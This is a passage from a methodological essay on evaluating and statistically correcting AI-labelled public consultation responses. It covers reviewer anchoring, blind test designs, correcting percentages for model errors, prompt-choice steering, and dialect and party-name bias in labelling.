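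| 1,500 from the campaign, single review | Consult with reviewer | about 0.86 |

In the single review, reviewers left 73% of the mappings unchanged. In the double review, the two reviewers ended up with identical themes for 65% of answers. The Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

Ranking themes by the reviewers' counts instead of Consult's moved them by half a place on average. Only four of 140 themes moved more than two places, and none moved more than three. The test left out themes found in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. The Incubator explained that a few mentions either way can move a rare theme many places without changing the overall picture. Leaving them out makes sense for a ranking, but it means the test doesn't show how reliably Consult labels the uncommon arguments that officials often say they are looking for.

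The Incubator also checked whether Consult did worse on answers from disabled people. Reviewers changed 27.0% of mappings for respondents who said they had a health condition or disability and 27.6% for those who said they had none. Average F1 was 0.819 for the first group and 0.815 for the second. Reviewers chose "None of the above", meaning that the theme list lacked the answer's argument, for 4.41% and 4.39% of answers respectively.

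For people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled, the "None of the above" rate was 5.80%, about a third higher. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00007), but, as the Incubator points out, very large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association, was 0.02, well below the 0.1 that conventionally counts as small.

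These results are somewhat reassuring, but the headline "We found no evidence of bias" is broader than the analysis, which tested only one characteristic, using a single yes-or-no question. People with learning disabilities and people with bad knees both answered yes, so a problem affecting only a small group might not show up in the average.

### What the reviewers had already seen

Reviewers in both phases of Pathways to Work saw Consult's themes before judging them. This can cause anchoring, where reviewers stay close to a model's answer because they saw it first. Anchoring would raise Consult's score directly. It would also raise agreement between reviewers, though usually by less, because both would stay close to the same starting point. The evaluation did not measure anchoring, so its size here can only be inferred.

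A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose reviewers accept a share *a* of the mappings without forming their own view, and label the rest as if they had never seen Consult's answer. Let *m* be how often Consult and such an independent reader would choose identical themes, and *h* how often two independent readers would. Then:

Consult matches a reviewer = a + (1 − a) × m

two reviewers match = a² + 2a(1 − a) × m + (1 − a)² × h

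If *a* is 0.3 and both *m* and *h* are 0.615, the formulas give the published figures of 73% and 65%. Consult would then be no closer to people than people are to each other. If *a* is 0.4, the published figures imply about 55% for Consult and 63% for people, so Consult would be worse. If *a* is zero, the published figures can be taken at face value. I chose the inputs in the first case to match the published figures, so the match is not evidence that reviewers accepted 30% of mappings unthinkingly, but the published percentages alone cannot rule it out.

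The review times don't settle the question either. The median was 19 seconds, and reviewers finished 78% of answers in under a minute. These reviews were not necessarily hasty, because most answers were short. Those that took 10 to 20 seconds to review averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about eight seconds, and a reviewer who has already checked a hundred answers knows the theme list. The Incubator notes that reviewers spent longer on longer answers. Even in reviews of under five seconds, they made an average of 0.40 changes per answer, so they were not simply accepting the model's labels.

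Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. In Scotland they had added 1,671 and removed 763. The Incubator attributes the larger number of additions to reviewers leaning more towards including themes than Consult does. Consult may also be missing themes. Possibly, though this is again an inference, reviewers add themes that are plainly missing but hesitate to remove debatable ones that are already ticked. Anchoring would then make Consult's unnecessary labels harder to detect than its omissions.

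### Comparing scores from different phases

The headline comparison of 0.816 with 0.710 is also weakened because the scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the two. The Incubator made sensible use of limited staff time by using the double review to measure how much people normally differ and the single review to test Consult on many more answers. But if the feedback made the themes clearer, two people reading the same answers in the single review would probably have agreed more as well, and nobody measured this.

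Consult's scores on the campaign answers differed widely between phases. In the double review, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single review, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator took the results together as a sign that Consult matches, and potentially surpasses, the usual agreement between people. The double review supports the claim that Consult roughly matches human agreement, but the claim that it may surpass it depends on comparing the 0.86 from the single review with the 0.48 from the double review.

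A rise from about 0.44 to 0.86 is far too large to be sampling error. Revised themes, different reviewers or a greater readiness to accept Consult's suggestions might explain it. The low scores in the double review show that those reviewers were clearly willing to disagree with Consult and with each other, which limits how much anchoring there could have been. An untouched mapping scores 1, so an average of 0.46 means that a reviewer left at most 46% of the scored mappings unchanged.

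### Evidence from readers who labelled from scratch

Consult did worse than human readers in an early test, although it did better than them in later ones. In November 2024, two policy advisers and a senior colleague labelled 600 answers from a past consultation, apparently without seeing Consult's themes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence treated the senior colleague's labels as correct. The advisers matched those labels 70% to 73% of the time, and Consult, then using GPT-4o, matched them 62% of the time. The official record describes Consult as comparable to one of the advisers, although 62% is below both. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, but the test suggests that Consult's lead over people in the later tests may depend partly on how the evaluators measured it.

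The Department for Transport tested the CAT against labels people made without seeing its output, and its F1 was 0.75. In another test, researchers corrected the tool's output, and F1 was 0.93. The department names anchoring as a risk in this design. The gap cannot be attributed to anchoring alone, because the tests used different questions and crowd workers supplied most of the independent labels.

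The two tests differed mainly in precision, which was 0.71 when people labelled from scratch and 0.96 when they corrected the tool's labels. Recall was similar, at 0.90 and 0.93. Independent readers had not chosen many of the tool's labels, but reviewers who saw those labels seldom removed any. Anchoring could explain this difference. It could also arise because people labelling from scratch overlook some themes and recognise them once the tool points them out.

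The department's researchers provide a small comparison that involves no AI. Two of them separately labelled 50 responses to one question about transport strategy, with a kappa of 0.77. To save time on two other questions from the same exercise, each labelled one question alone and then reviewed 10% of the other's work. Their reliability score rose to 0.99, but the report does not name the measure used. If it is kappa, nearly all the disagreement disappeared when the researchers checked labels instead of choosing them. If it is raw agreement, the score rose from 0.97, and about two thirds of the disagreement disappeared. The other two questions may have been easier, but people seem to defer to labels from a colleague as well as from a machine.

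On the 50 responses that the researchers labelled separately, their kappa with each other was 0.77, while the CAT's kappa with a person was only 0.60. The department's conclusion that the tool performs comparably to human experts is based mostly on labels from crowd workers, who labelled all but 100 of the 8,598 responses in its comparison of human and machine agreement. The crowd workers had a kappa of 0.52 among themselves and 0.56 with the CAT. Matching them is a lower standard than matching policy specialists, though 50 responses are too few to show how far the tool falls short of the specialists.

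The SNAP study's one annotator also changed about half of the labels after seeing the models' labels. The study had no comparison annotator who reconsidered without seeing other labels, so some of those changes might have happened anyway. Separating anchoring from other causes would require randomly assigning reviewers to see or not see the model's labels, which neither government team did.

### A blind test that would settle it

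The Incubator could run such an experiment on its next consultation. It would fix the theme list, the prompt and the model version, then draw 400 answers at random. For each answer, it would randomly assign two readers to label it from scratch and two others to correct Consult's mapping. Every reader would do both tasks across different answers, so that a few unusually strict readers could not distort the result.

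A fair comparison uses readers who label the answers from scratch. If their F1 with Consult is at least as high as their F1 with each other, on the same answers and with the same list, then Consult agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. The effect of showing reviewers Consult's labels is the difference between its score with them and its score with the independent readers.

That difference could be anchoring or useful help from the model. To find out which, a senior official would judge each disputed label against the text, without knowing who or what had proposed it. If the official agrees with most of the extra labels that reviewers accepted, seeing the model's answers made the reviewers more accurate. If the official rejects most of them, the reviewers were deferring to the model.

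The evaluators could also plant wrong labels in some of the mappings and count how many the reviewers remove. Reviewers should know in advance that this may happen, and someone must remove any remaining planted errors before counting themes. A department can use the same check during ordinary reviewing, when reviewers' attention is likely to drift after several hours.

Judging by the spread of scores in Pathways to Work, 400 answers would give each F1 to within about 0.03 to 0.05, easily enough to detect a gap like the one between 0.816 and 0.710. At a minute each, the 1,600 readings would take about 27 hours, plus the senior official's time. The single review in Pathways to Work must have taken far longer, at 373 hours for 70,738 reviews of 19 seconds each. Its large sample gave a margin of error of about 0.003, but more reviews of the same kind cannot remove anchoring.

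The council can test the model without repeating the whole experiment. Having two people label 400 responses from scratch would take about 13 hours, and would show whether the model agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. The Department for Transport treats a formal check of the mapping as optional for users of the CAT, and prefers to spend staff time on reviewing the themes. I think that is a mistake, because its own F1 scores against independent labels ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question. The department also found that small changes to a prompt affected the results, and that it had to revise and retest its prompts when it upgraded the model. A good score on last year's consultation is therefore weak evidence about this year's, and the council should label a new sample for each consultation.

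## Correcting percentages for the model's mistakes

Analysts can also correct a model's percentages with the hand-labelled responses they use to test it. The official evaluations report F1 scores and the stability of theme rankings, which don't show how far a percentage is from the truth. That error depends on the difference between the number of responses the model wrongly counts and the number it wrongly leaves out. An analyst can estimate this difference from the hand-labelled sample and subtract it from the model's count.

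### How an accurate classifier produces a false majority

Suppose a national ministry proposes to ban heavy lorries from all town centres and receives 20,000 individual responses. Of these, 9,600 (48%) support the ban and 10,400 do not. A language model labels each response as support or not support. Its recall is 95%, so it finds 9,120 of the supporters and misses 480. Its false-positive rate, the share of the other responses that it wrongly labels as support, is 12%, which adds 1,248. The ministry counts 10,368 supporters, or 51.8%. In general:

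reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Here that is 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.12 = 0.518. Although the model labelled 91% of the responses correctly, the ministry would announce a majority of 51.8% when the true share is 48%.

Misclassification bias is the error in a reported percentage when the classifier's mistakes do not cancel out. Here, 1,248 mistakes in one direction and 480 in the other leave a surplus of 768 responses, or 3.8 percentage points. With ten times as many responses, the error would still be 3.8 points. A less accurate model could give a better figure. For example, a model that missed 1,440 supporters and wrongly added 1,440 others would be only 86% accurate, but it would report the correct 48% support.

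The bias also depends on the true share. With the first model's error rates, the mistakes would cancel only if about 71% of respondents supported the ban. If 30% did, the ministry would report 37%, an error of nearly 7 points. So an analyst can't measure the bias in one consultation and subtract it in the next, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

The relative error can be largest for rare themes. Suppose 2% of the responses mention damage to old bridges, and the model finds 95% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other responses. The ministry would report 3.9%, nearly double the true figure, and about half the responses filed under that theme would not mention such damage.

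### Subtracting the average error

One way to correct the figure is to solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Medical researchers have long used this calculation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies the same idea to city council meetings, where a classifier identified which speakers were members of the public. Recall minus the false-positive rate was 0.719 on a hand-labelled sample of 1,761. Dividing by 0.719 widened the differences between cities, because a classifier with the same error rates everywhere makes places look more alike than they are.

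Prediction-powered inference is simpler. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the model's figure for the whole collection and subtract its average error on a random human-labelled sample:

corrected share = reported share − average of (model's label − human label)

Each label is 1 for support and 0 otherwise, so the error is 1 when the model wrongly counts a response as support, −1 when it misses a supporter, and 0 when the label is correct. In a random sample of 1,000 responses, the ministry should expect about 62 wrongly counted supporters and 24 missed ones. The average error is then (62 − 24)/1,000, or 3.8 percentage points, and subtracting it from 51.8% gives 48.0%.

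The sample will not contain exactly those numbers, so the corrected figure needs a margin of error:

margin (95%) = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of labelled responses)

The errors have a variance of 0.085, which gives a margin of 1.8 points. The ministry could instead ignore the model and use only the 1,000 human labels. Their variance is 0.25, so the margin would be 3.1 points, and it would take about 2,900 human labels to bring that down to 1.8. The difference matters here. A corrected estimate of 48%, give or take 1.8 points, rules out a majority among the respondents, while 48% give or take 3.1 does not. (If the ministry treats the 20,000 responses as a sample from some larger group, the margin of the corrected figure rises to 1.9. Neither margin covers the gap between respondents and the public.)

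The method needs no assumptions about how or why the model goes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for averages, it is the difference estimator, an old tool from survey sampling, and they extend the idea to other statistics. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this method has a smaller margin than the Rogan–Gladen calculation in large samples. In the ministry's case, the Rogan–Gladen calculation would give a margin of about 2.1 points.

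But subtracting the average error can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023), a follow-up to the original method, warns of this when the model's labels are inaccurate. It can easily happen when a theme is rare. For the bridges, the 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of about 0.9 points, and so does the corrected figure, so the model adds no precision. If the model's false-positive rate were 12%, the corrected margin would be 2.0 points.

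PPI++ deals with this by using the sample to estimate how much weight to give the model's labels, from none to full. For the bridges, the weight is about half, and the margin falls to roughly 0.6 points. Free software does the calculation, so there is little reason to use the original version for themes.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same model is a poor substitute for human labels. The vote can remove occasional errors, but it doesn't remove bias, because a model that misreads a response will usually misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times for each answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent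 ones.

### When the correction works

The labelled responses must be a random sample of the ones the ministry is counting, as they must be for testing the model. Otherwise the ministry will subtract the wrong error. Analysts can choose some kinds of response more often, such as doubtful ones, if they record each response's probability of being chosen and allow for it when estimating the error.

The analyst must also write the model's prompt without using the labelled sample, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the classifier was built without that data. If an analyst rewrites the prompt until the model does well on those 1,000 responses, it will probably do better on them than on the other 19,000, and the correction will be too small. The council that labelled 400 responses to test its model can use the same 400 to correct its percentages, provided it didn't use them to adjust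 the prompt.

Finally, the human labels must be accurate, because the method estimates how the readers would have labelled all 20,000 responses. If the readers take "this doesn't go far enough" as opposition to the ban, the corrected figure will repeat their mistake, and the margin of error will not reflect it. Careless mistakes by readers also harm the estimate. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* notes that some of a classifier's apparent errors are cases where the classifier is right and the human label is wrong.

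One random sample is enough for all the themes within a question, since readers can mark every theme in each response, but each question needs its own sample. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a method that shifts labelling effort towards the questions where it reduces error most. On a real survey with 68 questions, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. A department therefore loses little by labelling the same number of responses to each question.

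### Corrections to 17.7 million tweets

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) made such corrections in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*. They used an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to sort 17.7 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023 into three groups. Antagonising tweets treat an opponent as an enemy or insult them, critical tweets object to what someone does or thinks, and the rest do neither. They labelled 1,000 random tweets themselves and used prediction-powered inference to correct the percentage of tweets in each group. They also did this separately for left-leaning accounts, right-leaning accounts, and accounts they could not assign to either camp.

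| Tweets from | Antagonising: model | Antagonising: corrected | Critical: model | Critical: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 34.2% | 32.7% | 16.8% | 21.1% |
| Left-leaning | 28.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 23.8% |
| Right-leaning | 46.2% | 48.8% | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| Unassigned | 26.8% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 20.1% |

Across all accounts, the model overestimated the share of antagonising tweets by only 1.5 points, but its error for unassigned accounts was much larger. The labelled sample contained 279 tweets from these accounts. The model classified 88 of them as antagonising and the researchers classified 66, and the difference of 22 tweets gives a correction of 7.9 points. On the model's figures, unassigned accounts antagonise opponents almost as often as left-leaning accounts do and criticise them about half as often. After correction, they antagonise opponents much less often than left-leaning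 accounts do and criticise them at a similar rate. An analyst who applied the overall correction to every group would have missed this change.

The corrected figures have margins of about 2.5 points for all accounts and between 3.8 and 4.7 points for each group. Pournaki and Olbrich point out that a conventional calculation, which treats the model's labels as correct, would give a margin of 0.02 points for the whole collection. That margin is tiny because there are so many tweets, and it has almost nothing to do with the real uncertainty. A consultation report that gives a narrow margin "based on 100,000 responses" may have made the same mistake.

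The study also shows how hard it is to meet the conditions. The researchers disagreed on 256 of the 1,000 tweets before settling on final labels. They compared more than 30 models on the same 1,000 tweets that they used for the correction, so the chosen model's error may be slightly smaller on those tweets than on others. To track antagonising tweets over time, they subtracted the same error from every month's percentage. The reported rise from 28% to 37% between two ten-month periods is therefore the same size as in the model's uncorrected labels. It is sound only if the model's errors stayed constant while the topics changed, and the differences between accounts give reason to doubt that. A ministry that tracks opinion over time should label some responses from each period.

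### Comparing groups

Officials often want to know whether hauliers' views differ from residents', or whether support falls with distance from a town centre. Analysts usually answer these questions with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. If the model's labelling errors differ between groups, the regression can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

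Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces the model's label with a corrected value before running the regression. A response that nobody has labelled by hand keeps its predicted label. For a response in the human-labelled sample:

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ probability of selection

The ministry labels 1,000 of 20,000 responses, so the probability of selection is 1/20. A response wrongly labelled as support gets 1 − 20 = −19, and a missed supporter gets 0 + 20 = 20. These values fall far outside the range of 0 to 1 because each labelled response stands in for 20. The average over all 20,000 responses is exactly the figure that prediction-powered inference gives. The full method also improves the predicted labels by using the sample to learn how the human labels relate to the model's labels and other facts about each response.

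Some responses can have a higher probability of being chosen for labelling than others, as long as the analyst knows every probability and none is zero. If only 400 of the 20,000 responses come from hauliers, the ministry could label a random half of those and one in 25 of the rest. It would then have 200 labelled responses from hauliers, compared with about 20 if it had chosen 1,000 responses with equal probability.

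### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

The most extensive evidence on uncorrected labels comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). They took 37 labelling tasks, including stance, topic and ideology, from 21 published social science datasets. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and others on the model labels, and checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

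The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The 31% is the average of the 26% and the combined 36%. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

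The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. More accurate labelling generally reduced it, but one task had a risk of 50% despite an F1 of 0.93. Agreement between human labellers did not predict the risk at all. A department therefore can't assume that the model's counts are safe because its themes are clear enough for people to agree on.

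### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether someone could deliberately get a wrong result by trying different models and prompts. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hid a real one in 68.1%.

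In the ministry's example, this can happen without any obviously bad choices. One prompt, which has the error rates in the first example, counts qualified support such as "yes, if deliveries are exempt" and gives 51.8%. A stricter prompt counts only explicit support, which lowers recall to 88% and the false-positive rate to 5%, and gives 44.8%. Both are 91% to 92% accurate, and an official could defend either. Someone who tries both and keeps the one that looks right may not think of it as choosing the answer. Correcting both figures with the same human labels removes most of this freedom, because it brings them back towards 48%. Some room for choice remains within the margin of error.

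Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model of risk could explain. But that model explained only 15% of the total variance, and the finding covers only two features of a prompt, whether it included worked examples and how detailed it was. A better prompt may also reduce risk by raising accuracy, which the analysis counted separately. The finding is compatible with results being easy to steer, because a new prompt can change which conclusions are wrong without making wrong conclusions rarer overall. An analyst who can flip a result by rewording a prompt therefore still can't rely on careful wording to make the result right.

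### What correction costs

Correcting for a model's mistakes can make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of sampling, correction and model choice. Simply mixing human and model labels left a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought that rate down to about the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly because the corrected intervals are wider to reflect the model's errors, so a small difference between hauliers and residents may no longer be statistically significant.

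More surprisingly, human labels alone did better on average than any method that used the models. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritise human labelling over more sophisticated models. I would not apply that directly to a large consultation, because many of their datasets were small. When a task has only 2,000 texts, 1,000 human labels already cover half, so a model can add little. The ministry's 1,000 labels cover 5% of its responses.

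Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, got a more favourable result with newer models. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then compared groups using these labels and a few hundred human ones. Design-based supervised learning gave smaller errors than the human labels alone for every model on every dataset. On the protest reports, the typical error in an estimated difference between groups was 4.3 to 4.4 points, against 5.2 for human labels alone. Simply subtracting the model's errors did slightly worse than the human labels alone on the protest reports and clearly worse on the comments, as expected from PPI++.

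Wang and Li also asked each model to give a probability for every category instead of a single label. Using these probabilities reduced the error of the corrected estimates in all nine comparisons, by up to 21% with plain subtraction and up to 4% with design-based supervised learning. The Department for Transport found its own tool's probabilities useless for spotting doubtful labels, so an agency should check that its own model's probabilities vary before relying on them.

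In their results for the protests, the uncorrected labels from all three models, with typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 points, were closer to the truth on average than any corrected version. When a model's bias is small, correcting it with a few hundred human labels can add more error through noise than it removes. But an analyst can only find out how small the bias is by labelling a sample, and the uncorrected figure has no trustworthy margin of error.

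### How far the 31% applies now

The chance that a consultation report is wrong may be higher or lower than 31%. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if a result crossed the line of statistical significance, and the risk was highest, at close to 70%, for results near that line. A percentage in a consultation report can be slightly off without misleading anyone. About half of their hypotheses compared texts that contained some keyword with texts that didn't, which is seldom what an official wants to know. On the other hand, they left out texts on which human labellers disagreed, whereas a ministry has to deal with ambiguous responses.

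The models are also old, and include GPT-4o and the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for reasoning. Risk fell as models improved, though with diminishing returns to size within each family, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Wang and Li's protest results fit that expectation, but they cover the size of errors rather than how often conclusions change.

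The choice of model still matters with newer models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even frontier models continue to disagree, and argues that choosing one means choosing a particular pattern of errors, which can change the results of a later analysis. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested deliberate steering on 20 models, including some released in 2026, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged which of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories on the second day, when the true rate was about half. In the other, they looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed.

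Some combinations of prompt and settings still produced false results on the newer models. But a combination that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next model released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The diary figure is weak evidence because the researchers counted 53 out of 100 as a false result. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times about 31% of the time, so about 69% of the false results would have failed to reappear by chance alone. The researchers report that the finding also held at other thresholds.

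Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. A ministry can more easily publish its stance prompt, model and correction method before a consultation opens, when there are no responses to tune them to. It can't settle the theme list that early, but it can do so before anyone sees the counts.

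### What to report

A report that gives a percentage based on a model's labels should state the corrected figure, its margin of error, how people labelled the sample, and every combination of model and prompt that anyone tried. The ministry's might read:

> We estimate that 48.0% of the 20,000 individual responses supported the ban, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. A language model labelled every response and put support at 51.8%. Two people separately labelled 1,000 randomly chosen responses without seeing the model's labels, then settled their disagreements. The model had wrongly counted 62 of these responses as supporting the ban and missed 24 that did. We chose the main prompt before the consultation opened and later tried five other combinations of model and prompt. The six figures ranged from 44.8% to 51.8% before correction and from 47.3% to 48.6% after it.

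The two error counts take up one sentence, and with them any reader can redo the subtraction.

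## Checking whose views are misread or left out

The ministry can correct its overall percentage and still misreport what a particular group thinks. Suppose it switches to a better model that labels 95% of the 20,000 responses correctly. People writing in a second language sent 8% of the responses, and the model labels only 70% of theirs correctly.

| Responses from | Number | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
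|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 1,600 | 480 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 18,400 | 520 | 97.2% |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

Nearly half the mistakes fall on 8% of the responses, and an official who sees only the 95% has no reason to suspect it.

Suppose also that 960 of the 1,600 (60%) support the lorry ban, and that all 480 mistakes are supporters whom the model labelled as opponents. The ministry would then report 30% support among second-language writers. Because the group is small, its errors lower the national figure by only 2.4 points. Prediction-powered inference would correct the national figure, but a chart of support by language would still show 30% unless the ministry corrected each group separately.

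To compare the model's accuracy across groups, a ministry needs enough labelled responses from each. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 80 from second-language writers, so an estimate of 70% accuracy for them would have a margin of error of 10 points. Labelling 270 of the 1,600 responses from these writers would halve that margin. For a group that sent 1% of the responses, the sample would contain about ten, and even if the model labelled all ten correctly, that would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. A ministry that compares twenty groups should also expect about one to stand out by chance, so it should confirm any gap on newly labelled responses. Consult's evaluators compared groups only by disability.

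The human readers also have to understand the responses. If they misread a dialect in the same way as the model, the test will count their shared mistake as agreement.

### Dialect and plain writing

Researchers were measuring how errors differed between groups before governments used language models. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) examined two hundred sentiment systems for gender and race bias, and Sap and colleagues (2019) documented bias against African American English in hate speech detection. The second finding matters to any council that automatically screens out abusive responses, because the filter removes wrongly flagged responses before anyone analyses them.

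African American English has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a language model translated 17,479 tweets from this dialect into Standard American English, and six open-weight models labelled the sentiment of both versions. Because translation can shift meaning, the researchers also had each tweet translated back into the dialect. They then looked at tweets whose label stayed the same after the round trip and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers.

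Among these tweets, four of the models gave the standard version a different label in 13% to 21% of cases. The other two, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, did so in 48% and 42%. But those two also often changed their label between two dialect versions of the same tweet, so general instability explains much of their inconsistency. The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it does not show which label is wrong when two differ. Testing the models on reworded Standard English tweets as well would help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording in general.

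The evidence of a dialect effect is much weaker for stance detection. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, on 339 tweets about US politicians that a program had classed as African American English and 339 in Standard English. The models' chance of recognising a known supporter or opponent differed between the two groups by only 4 to 9 points on average. The abstract says that models associate the dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, but in the results only one of the five does so, and only slightly.

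The complexity of the writing made more difference. Dubreuil and colleagues measured it with a standard readability formula, in which a high score means an easy text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in posts from a debating website when the posts were easy to read. Most of the models tended to take simple posts as support for marijuana and complex ones as opposition. There was hardly any such effect for posts about abortion. The 40-point difference is based on few posts, since fewer than 200 opposed marijuana and these were spread over four levels of reading difficulty. The ministry can still easily copy the method, because the readability formula needs only the text. Analysts can compare error rates for plain and elaborate writing without asking anyone for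 personal details.

Training may contribute to dialect bias. Developers often train language models using reward models, which score possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language, another name for the dialect. Buying a model from another part of the world is unlikely to help. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several regions. Nine associated the dialect's speakers with more negative adjectives when describing them as neighbours, and all ten did so when describing them as roommates. These results concern how models describe speakers, so they don't show how often a model would mislabel a speaker's response.

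### The writer's politics

A model may also read the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, whether 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about it. The models saw each statement once without a party name and once with the name of each of four parties. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" was changed to begin "We Greens stand for".

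Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name made it 6.7 points more likely. The name of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party swayed ten human coders, but those of the two centrist parties did not. The models also reacted more strongly. In a calculation that treats both experiments alike, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 for models. (The 13.9 comes from a more conservative calculation.)

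Knowing which party made a statement can help a reader understand it. For example, a far-right party that promises an "objective" immigration policy probably means a stricter one. But a consultation is supposed to record what each respondent wrote, and a model that relies on the party name could miss a Green councillor's opposition to the lorry ban.

The ministry can remove signatures and party names before labelling, unless a response's argument depends on them. It can also run a swap test, in which the model labels the same 200 responses several times, with a different party name inserted each time, and an analyst counts how many labels change. This test isolates the effect of the name and needs no human labels. It cannot show which label is right, so it does not replace comparing the model's labels with those of human readers.

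### What summaries leave out

A rare argument can be missed even when every response is labelled correctly. Suppose one solicitor, out of 20,000 respondents, points out that the law behind the lorry ban covers only roads that councils maintain, so the ministry cannot apply it to main roads. This could force the ministry to drop part of the policy, but the argument will come last in any ranking by frequency. A random sample of 1,000 responses has a 5% chance of including it, and a 1,000-word overview that gave every respondent equal space would have no room for it.

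Arguments that only one person makes can together be a large share of all the arguments in a debate. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that, across 195 debates in the *New York Times*, 65.3% of the main arguments were each made by only one writer. Consultation responses are probably more repetitive, since newspapers have reason to choose contributors who disagree in interesting ways. In essays that language models wrote for the same debates, only 3.4% of the main arguments were unique. Respondents who let a chatbot choose their arguments may therefore leave out unusual ones before the ministry receives anything, though those who supply their own points should lose less.

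Filters that look harmless can also exclude particular groups of people. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite to US regulators, excluded comments shorter than two pages because earlier work suggested they seldom had much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. The filter made sense for a study of citations, but if an agency copied it, most of the people excluded would be private citizens. The agency could also miss important short comments, such as a one-sentence warning about a weak bridge.

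When language models summarise people's opinions, they cover minority views less fully than majority ones, according to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from most people's. They then had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise the opinions, and a separate model rated how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

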